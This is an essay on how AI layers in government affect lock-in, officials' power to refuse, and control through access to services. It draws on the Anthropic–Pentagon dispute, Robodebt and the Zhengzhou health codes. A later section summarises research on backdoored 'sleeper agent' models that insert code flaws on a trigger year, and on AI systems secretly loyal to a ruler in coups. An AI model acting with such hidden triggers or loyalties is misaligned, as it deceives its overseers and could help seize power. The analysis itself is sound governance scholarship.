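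AI-written code may make the layer harder to replace. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably identify software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after the fact. A government would therefore find it almost impossible to remove all the code Anthropic's models had worked on. This matters if a government bans a supplier outright, but less in an ordinary change of supplier, because finished code keeps running after the agency stops paying for the tool that wrote it. The more common problem is probably code that no current employee understands. AI could also help here by explaining old programs and translating them into newer languages, so it may remove some obstacles to switching while adding others.

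Agencies usually run an old and a new system side by side for a while, and they need people who can tell which is right when the two disagree. Staff cuts like those described at the Social Security Administration make such people scarce.

People can also lose a skill while they stay in the job. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months after its introduction with those from the three months before.

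The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. The study was observational, and the centres did far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the rate before AI arrived. If lost skill were the only cause, one would expect the doctors to have done at least as well with AI as they had before it arrived.

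The result applies only loosely to office work. A benefits adjudicator can reread a file or ask a colleague, while a doctor has to notice a growth on a moving image within moments, so any loss of skill should be slower and easier to catch in an office. But an adjudicator may never learn that she wrongly refused someone, whereas a laboratory tells the doctor whether the growth she removed was an adenoma. New adjudicators who have always worked from AI summaries may not acquire the skill at all. Some officials will probably get worse at unaided work, but the Polish figures can't be used to estimate by how much.

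Rules also accumulate around a system. To go back to human judgement in home care, Australia would have to change both the software and the rules that bind its assessors. OMB's mandate similarly makes Login.gov harder to replace.

### Old computers and cloud contracts

Governments were slow to replace their systems long before they bought AI. In *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO also noted that the government spends more than 100 billion dollars a year on information technology, typically about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

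The security weaknesses are better evidence of lock-in than the 80 percent figure or the systems' age, because agencies kept using systems they knew to be unsafe. Even an excellent system costs money to run, and an old one may not be worth replacing. Lock-in can last for decades. The tax agency has been trying since around 2000 to replace its main file on individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s.

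In Britain, customers who rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rarely change provider, although cloud computing was supposed to make such changes easier. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. Some were no doubt content, but the regulator also blamed technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. The figure covers both private and public customers.

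AI contracts are now accumulating in the same way. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) reports that the value of British public-sector AI contracts grew by more than 800 percent between 2018 and 2025, to £3.35 billion across more than 1,500 contracts. These figures measure spending, and many of the contracts may be easy to leave. In 2026 the United States had to find out how easily it could leave one AI supplier.

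### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of them except its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for the mass surveillance of Americans.

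The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department argued that the military must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors.

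On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

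Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and his department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from every system.

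The ban soon softened. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 26 March Lin suspended the government-wide ban and the designation that was before her court. In April senior White House officials met the company to discuss Mythos, its new model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and press reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Goodwin and Salem describe this period as a retreat by the administration. The injunction must have been part of the reason, but it didn't require anyone to start using a new model.

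The two designations have fared differently in court:

- **California.** On 27 August Lin struck down the designation before her, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.
- **Washington, D.C.** The federal appeals court there refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it did not want to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", meaning the war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

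Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority of the appeals court in Washington feared a restricted model might stop working during an operation. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the legal question is "what Anthropic does, not why", in a passage quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

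On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use it.

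### How dependent was the government?

The civilian agencies did not depend heavily on Claude. According to Lin's order, GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of the president's announcement. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and a contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model. Much of the work they used it for was probably general office work that several products could do. But the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies" only after it had decided to disable Claude, which suggests it had no complete list of what relied on Claude.

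The military was more dependent. Goodwin and Salem point out that the data company Palantir had built Claude into platforms used for operations involving Iran, and that Microsoft and Amazon also include it in products used across the government. Goodwin and Salem take the six-month phase-out as a sign that the security concern was not genuine, but it seems better evidence of dependence. A department at war would need time to replace a tool even if it distrusted the maker.

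The 180 days ran out on 1 September, but removal was still going on at the end of that month. The lawsuits make it hard to know how much of the delay was technical. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", which did not rule out other uses. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story. If he was right, the military needed at most nine months to move its most sensitive work to other models. That is a long time in a war, though far shorter than the tax agency's quarter of a century.

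Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that some contractors may now have to identify and report every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in their government work.

### Who could withhold what

Anthropic could forbid two uses, but its usage policy was only a contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in California, it also could not alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. So Goodwin and Salem's warning that one company could "destabilize" critical functions seems too strong if it means a sudden shutdown of these military copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers could cut off a customer much faster.

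Anthropic had more influence before delivery, because it can train its models to refuse some requests. It could also withhold its next model, and a department left with an old copy would soon fall behind. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court relied partly on this power over training and new versions.

The government could withhold much more than Anthropic could. It could cancel the company's contracts, and it could also frighten off other customers and threaten to take what the company would not sell. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which suggests it did not think the department was trapped.

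Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as theatre.

The Americans the department might have watched had no part in these negotiations. Goodwin and Salem find it troubling that a company's resolve, rather than a law, stood in the way of this surveillance. They are right that this is a poor safeguard, and it gets weaker as suppliers become easier to replace, because a government can then switch to one that objects less.

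### Changing the model and changing the layer

The speed of the civilian agencies supports one reply to worries about lock-in, which is that models can be easy to replace. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and anyone can download and run open-weight models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several makers. An agency with well-designed software can sometimes switch models in an afternoon.

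An agency can replace a model easily for much office work, but the change takes longer in sensitive work because somebody has to approve the replacement. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. Models also behave differently from one another, so an agency that changes models has to check again for problems. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and it needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem.

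When an agency changes the model, the rest of the layer stays in place. People's accounts, the records that agencies share and the procedures that staff follow are much harder to replace than the model. For illustration, if 50 million people each needed 20 minutes to prove their identity again, they would spend about 17 million hours on it. Hardly any of that time would appear in the agency's budget.

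A government could stop depending on any one AI company and still be unable to afford to replace the mediation layer. If it switched companies, a claimant might notice that the assistant had a new name or a different manner, but she would sign in with the same account, and the same agency would decide her claim from the same file.

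## What happens to officials' power to refuse

The high cost of replacing a layer would matter less if the officials who work with it could still stop its misuse. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, since no president can personally read a nation's tax returns, arrest protesters and stop pensions. These people all have some discretion in how they do the work.

Suppose a minister tells a benefits agency to stop paying as many people as it can in a district that voted against her. An adjudicator who dislikes the order can leave the district's files at the bottom of the pile, or read the rules leniently, so that a borderline medical report counts in the claimant's favour. She can also tell a journalist or a legislator, or refuse openly and risk her job. Managers can't easily tell deliberate delay or leniency from ordinary slowness or kindness, so those two responses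 are probably the most common. Leaks are rarer but can have much larger effects. Goodwin and Salem cite a career civil servant whose disclosure about President Trump's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine led to impeachment proceedings. They also argue that civil servants give legislators early warning of problems that no law anticipated.

### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920 the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops. The elected government fled and Kapp declared himself chancellor. But senior civil servants ignored his instructions, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. Trade unions called a general strike that stopped trains and cut off much of Berlin's water and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

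The strike probably did more to defeat Kapp than the civil servants' refusal did, though their effects are hard to separate. He had the soldiers to occupy the ministries but could not run them. Refusal did not always help democracy that week, since the army's senior commanders also declined when the elected government wanted them to put down the rebels.

### How much protection numbers give

In a simple model, an order needs *n* people, each of whom independently refuses or exposes it with probability *p*, and one refusal or exposure is enough to stop it. The probability that the order passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *n* grows. The middle column of the table sets *p* at 2 percent.

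| People needed | Chance the order passes if they choose independently | Chance it passes if they share a mood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 91% |
| 35 | 49% | 62% |
| 200 | 2% | 50% |

A ruler who needed only five people to do what used to take two hundred would go from almost certain failure to probable success, without having to persuade or threaten anybody.

But officials do not choose independently. They share a boss and often a political outlook, and they watch what happens to colleagues who object. The last column shows what happens if half the time they are all too frightened or too loyal to refuse, and the rest of the time each refuses with probability 4 percent. The average chance that an official refuses is still 2 percent, but the order that needs two hundred people now passes half the time. A large staff therefore protects people least where fear or loyalty is strongest.

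The model also assumes that one refusal is enough, which is often false. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. About a dozen of roughly 500 men stepped forward. More dropped out once the killing began, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day.

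When stopping an order takes many refusals, it can help if officials refuse together. If two hundred officials each refuse independently with probability 2 percent, about four will refuse on average, and twenty almost never will. Suppose instead that nobody refuses on nine occasions out of ten, but on the tenth each official refuses with probability 20 percent. The average is still four, but on the tenth occasion about forty refuse, which may be enough to stop the order. Something like this may have happened in Berlin, where officials could see that others were refusing. The formula helps explain why numbers matter, but it is not a reliable way to predict whether a particular order will succeed.

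### From the counter to the configuration

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers partly make the policies they carry out. They have too many cases, and the rules never quite fit them. So they develop habits about whom to help first and which breaches to overlook, and the public experiences these habits as the policy.

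In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed officials' discretion, using the Dutch agencies that paid student grants and collected traffic fines as examples. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and decides the case. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, the official types answers into a program that largely determines the result. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software handles the case from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. For example, when a camera photographs a speeding car, the system finds the owner and sends a fine.

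Some discretion survives this change, but different people exercise it. If a student grant depends on living away from home, somebody has to decide whether a student who spends every weekend with her parents qualifies. Caseworkers used to decide this one student at a time, but now a system designer decides it once for everybody, usually without parliament noticing. Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in speed and equal treatment but worried that designers were in effect making law.

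The people who design a system can refuse orders too, and changing an old benefits system takes programmers, testers and lawyers. Language models could shrink that group further, because people can instruct them in ordinary sentences. A political appointee with the right permissions might change how an AI layer treats a group of claimants without asking a programmer, which would leave discretion with whoever controls the configuration. Goodwin and Salem expect much of this control to be exercised through purchasing contracts, which involve less public notice than formal rule-making and are easier for political officials to dominate.

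In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compare the civil service to ballast, because its size and continuity slow down any new leader. They argue that if AI replaced most civil servants, a leader could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group "with a single prompt change". They grant that the same speed could let a newly elected government do what its voters asked for.

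Their essay describes a possible future that agencies were not close to when it was written. Seven months later, Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* found few successful examples of automation by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A well-run agency would also require someone to test and approve any change to a prompt, so the change would still need some people's cooperation. But the agency's leaders can usually waive that requirement, which is much easier than replacing thousands of caseworkers.

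### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government automating a decision that officials used to make and continuing despite their objections. The scheme used arithmetic rather than AI. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme worked.

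For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Staff followed up about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue about 867,000 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible.

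The tax office held yearly income totals, but under Australian law benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. If someone did not reply or could not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. For example, a man might earn 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits and truthfully declare no income. The system would treat him as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, including those when he earned nothing. The department would then demand money back, often with a 10 percent penalty.

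Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department nevertheless expanded the scheme in September 2016 from around 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

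Some staff understood the problem early. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts how Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote in 2016 that staff were being asked "to commit a fraudulent act". In early 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, to say that others were misleading her about the scheme, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*. Taylor was one of several people who found the fault before the government stopped:

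| Who found fault | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy | Late 2014 | The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and said that no new law was needed |
| Colleen Taylor | 2016 and early 2017 | The scheme continued |
| Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | While the scheme ran | The department corrected the individual debts but kept averaging |
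| Outside solicitors | August 2018 | Nobody finalised their draft advice or acted on it |
| The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | September 2019 | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme sooner. But senior officials gave him a false account of the legal advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the scheme followed the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years.

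The scheme continued partly because the government had told the public that the package containing Robodebt would save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. Investigators disagree about how much dishonesty was involved. The royal commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined five officials and the former minister Scott Morrison, and found that two of the officials had acted corruptly. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other, Serena Wilson, had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission also blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager, and a compliance branch that knew little social security law and did not properly consult the department's lawyers.

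According to The Mandarin, Wilson herself had raised concerns about averaging before the scheme began. Her case suggests that *p* can change for the same person. An official who doubts a proposal may defend it two years later, when admitting the fault would expose her own part in it.

Staff could also see that refusal was risky. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *If the RoboDebt Internal Whistleblower Had Gone Public* argues that Taylor would probably have been prosecuted if she had taken her evidence to the press. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing over mistreatment she says followed her objections. The government denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's legality, according to HR Leader. Officials who went along with the scheme faced milder consequences.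 The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) investigated 16 people. It found breaches on 97 occasions, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers, but only four of those responsible still worked in the public service and could be sanctioned.

Robodebt supports the worry about automation in one important respect. Under the old process, nobody owed anything until an official had worked through the case, so a slow or doubtful official protected the claimant. Robodebt raised a debt unless someone intervened. Quietly resisting by delaying cases or reading them leniently became much less effective, which left staff with complaints and leaks.

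Robodebt also shows that human officials may give citizens little protection. The online system worked so badly that the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years, until people outside the department ended it by going to court. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules in automated systems.

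The government repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.75 billion in debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records compensation of about 112 million in 2022 and another 475 million that a court approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. The scheme did not entrench anyone, and none of these inquiries suggests it was meant to. Voters removed the government in 2022, and its successor set up the royal commission.

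### Replacing the people a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups have needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work. The paper is mainly about future systems that match or surpass human experts in fields such as military strategy, cyber attack and persuasion.

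"AI-Enabled Coups" distinguishes two kinds of dangerous loyalty in AI systems. A system has a *singular loyalty* if its makers or owners openly build it to obey one leader, even against the law. A head of state might insist on this for military or administrative systems and describe it as ordinary obedience to the chain of command. A system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve everyone but covertly advances one person's interests. Such systems might pass their loyalty on to later models they help build. The paper also warns that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give them an advantage regardless of the systems' loyalties.

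Secret loyalties are still hypothetical, but researchers have built something similar on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Detection may still be possible. In a later Anthropic exercise, three of four teams found a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, which suggests outside inspectors would need such access.

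In terms of the earlier model, two hundred copies of one AI system are closer to one official than to two hundred. If they all respond alike and the system has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the order passes 98 percent of the time. A ruler could also try different wordings on a private copy until it complied. Sounding out human officials is more dangerous, because any of them might tell others what the ruler is planning.

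The same uniformity could protect people. If a model reliably refused unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, and nobody could pressure it by threatening a family or pension, as they could with an official. In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. This is a good reason not to assume that AI must weaken the check. But the protection depends on the government choosing to use such a model, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense shows that a government may look for a supplier that objects less. The model would also have to recognise the order as unlawful. Robodebt's Cabinet proposal said that no new law was needed, and an AI system that relied on it might well have calculated the debts.

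Another reply is that human discretion does great harm. In the American South before 1965, local registrars could ask Black citizens who wanted to vote to interpret a passage of the state constitution, and could decide for themselves whether the answer was good enough. The federal government had to take this discretion away to enforce the right to vote. Officials can also use the discretion that lets them quietly help claimants to demand bribes. Discretion can make outcomes arbitrary too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same court to 88 percent.

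This objection seems right about everyday decisions, where consistent software may well treat people better than tired or prejudiced officials do. The case for keeping human discretion is strongest for rare orders that do serious harm. A government could therefore automate most routine approvals and still require several people to agree before it cuts off a large group's income.

### Whether a human reviewer restores the check

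Many governments promise that a person will review what the software recommends. Whether this helps depends partly on *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have good reason to doubt it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

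Goodwin and Salem write that research consistently finds that people trust AI recommendations over human judgement. Findings from studies of public decisions are more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

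Real agencies also differ in how readily their staff overrule a program. Polish job centres began using one in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Some results were no doubt correct, but clerks also lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, during a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family and real authority to disagree.

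Human review can catch mistakes if reviewers have time, their own sources of information and permission to overrule the system. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails.

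Even a careful reviewer may miss deliberate misuse, because she sees one file at a time. Suppose someone changes the configuration so that the layer recommends refusing 24 percent of claims from one district instead of 20 percent. A reviewer who handles 30 of those claims a week would see about seven refusals instead of six, each with a plausible reason. She might be willing to expose an unlawful order, but she would not have received one. To notice the change, she would need figures for the whole district or a record of who had altered the configuration.

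## How access to services becomes a means of control

A ruler who no longer needs many officials' cooperation still needs a way to punish or reward citizens. One option is *conditional access*, which ties a service or right to a person's status in the mediation layer. Most conditional access is ordinary and useful. For example, American parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support can't get a passport until they deal with the debt.

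It usually works in four steps:

1. An agency attaches a status to a person's identity, such as "in debt", "infected" or "called up".
2. Other services check the status before they help her.
3. Someone with the right permissions can change it.
4. She learns of the change when a service refuses her.

Child-support debtors have some protection because a law sets the condition, and the parent receives a notice and can contest the debt before the penalty applies. The arrangement becomes more dangerous if officials can change a person's status for reasons not set out in law, or without telling anyone. The penalty also becomes harsher as more services check the same status, even if nobody votes to increase it.

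### What a person can notice

A mediation layer can be used to treat someone badly in several ways, and refusal is the easiest to notice. The table shows how four of them could be used against the disability claimant from the earlier example.

| What happens | What she notices | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of her claim | The refusal, though perhaps not the real reason | An appeal that forces the agency to give reasons |
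| Delay | A long wait that looks like any other backlog | Waiting times for many claimants, compared by group |
| Selective information, such as silence about a benefit she could claim | Nothing | The same test questions from different accounts |
| Unequal help, such as fewer warnings about mistakes on her form | Perhaps that the assistant is not very good | A comparison of many people's conversations and results |

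Even delay takes some effort to prove. Suppose waiting times typically vary by about 30 days around the average, and someone adds 10 days for one group. A journalist with one claimant's case could not prove the delay, because an outsider would need records of about 140 claims from that group and 140 from others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The best-known cases of deliberate misuse are refusals, perhaps because officials prefer refusal or because the other methods are rarely discovered.

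### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the Covid pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones. According to Sixth Tone, the code determined whether they could enter public places and use services, and a red code was only for infected people and their close contacts.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand answers. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some people arrived with green codes that turned red after the authorities identified them as aggrieved depositors.

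Zhengzhou's discipline commission, a Communist Party body, found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 people, as Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post. Only 446 of them were in the city, so most were people the officials wanted to keep away. Two senior members of the city's epidemic headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, "decided without authorisation" to do this, according to the statement quoted by Asia Financial. Three others, including staff of the city's Big Data Bureau, carried out the decision, so it took only five people to restrict the movements of more than a thousand.

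The scheme came to light quickly because its victims knew they had followed the health rules and could compare codes with other depositors. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, reported their accounts on 15 June. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the commission opened an investigation two days later, after complaints online and to the media, and announced penalties on 22 June. Asia Financial reports that Feng lost his party credentials and the other four received demerits.

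Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* reports that, despite these penalties, depositors' codes turned red again the following month without explanation. Hundreds of depositors still demonstrated in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and within days the authorities began to repay customers with smaller deposits.

The officials hardly needed AI for this, because the city had a database with a colour for each person. They presumably needed only a list of depositors and permission to edit the colours.

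### Russia's draft register

In Russia the law itself sets the conditions, whereas the Zhengzhou officials broke the rules of their system. Russian men had often avoided conscription by evading the official who came to hand them a summons. In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that made electronic summonses equal to paper ones. The authorities can now post a summons to a man's account on Gosuslugi, the state services portal, and it legally counts as served after seven days even if he never reads it, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

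A central register holds each man's address, employer, education, tax and pension records, medical data and court history, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) describes. The law attaches two sets of restrictions to a summons:

- **At once, or nearly so:** he may not leave the country.
- **If he has not reported within 20 days:** he may not register as self-employed, start a business, borrow money, register property or vehicles, or drive.

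ThePrint adds that the authorities may also restrict some state benefits.

Accounts differ on when the travel ban begins. *4.3.3. Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), says it starts the day an official enters the summons, while The Moscow Times says it starts seven days later. According to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026), the ban now starts as soon as any notice appears in the register, including a request to update personal details. Before 2026, men could avoid the ban outside the two annual draft seasons, but conscription now runs all year.

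The register has taken effect more slowly than the law suggests. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow conscripts issued notices barring them from leaving the country* (2024) reports that some men in Moscow received notices in November 2024 that they could not travel. School of Conscription, a rights group, called these "nothing more than intimidation" and knew of nobody who had faced a restriction. The register went into use nationwide in May 2025, after a trial in three regions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). From September the authorities applied travel bans widely, but Meduza reports that men who left despite a ban often outnumbered those border guards stopped. The other restrictions rarely took effect in practice. Enforcement seemed to be changing in March 2026, so the gap between the law and its effects may be closing.

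The ban can be hard to lift once it applies. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Blocks First Citizen From Leaving Country Under New Digital Draft Registry* quotes a man whom border officers turned back. They told him that they could do nothing and that only his local draft office could lift the ban, in person. A man who thinks the ban is a mistake therefore has to go to the office that may call him up. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet and has reason to stress the register's harshness, but its report fits the other accounts.

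The register is a database that collects records from other agencies and applies fixed rules to dates, and none of these accounts describes any AI in it. Even so, the register lets the draft office affect a man's dealings with banks, property registries and border guards without anyone there having to agree that he deserves it.

The register can be defended. Many democracies have had conscription, and a government may reasonably enforce it. For about four decades, the United States denied federal student aid to men who had not registered for a possible draft. Databases can also spare people trouble. According to Mosgolaw, a Russian draft board may now grant a deferment from the records alone, so the man need not appear. But a government can easily turn this power against its critics. In September 2022, before the register was in use, Russian police handed draft papers to men they had detained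 at protests against mobilisation.

### Losing rations by accident

Conditional access can also do great harm when nobody means to punish anyone. India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through licensed shops, but some dealers sell part of it elsewhere and record it as delivered. To prevent this, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a member of each household to prove their identity at the shop, usually with a fingerprint that a machine checked against the national Aadhaar database.

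Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied the change with the state government's help in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). The government introduced the identity verification requirement at different times in 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, and the researchers chose at random which would go first. They could then measure *leakage*, the difference between how much grain the government sent out and how much households said they received.

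The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce leakage. A dealer could still ask for a fingerprint and hand over less grain than he recorded. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 percent less than similar households elsewhere.

In 2017 the state also used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and sent less to shops that should have had plenty. This step, called reconciliation, coincided with a large fall in leakage. But some dealers no longer had the grain, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Over the course of the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

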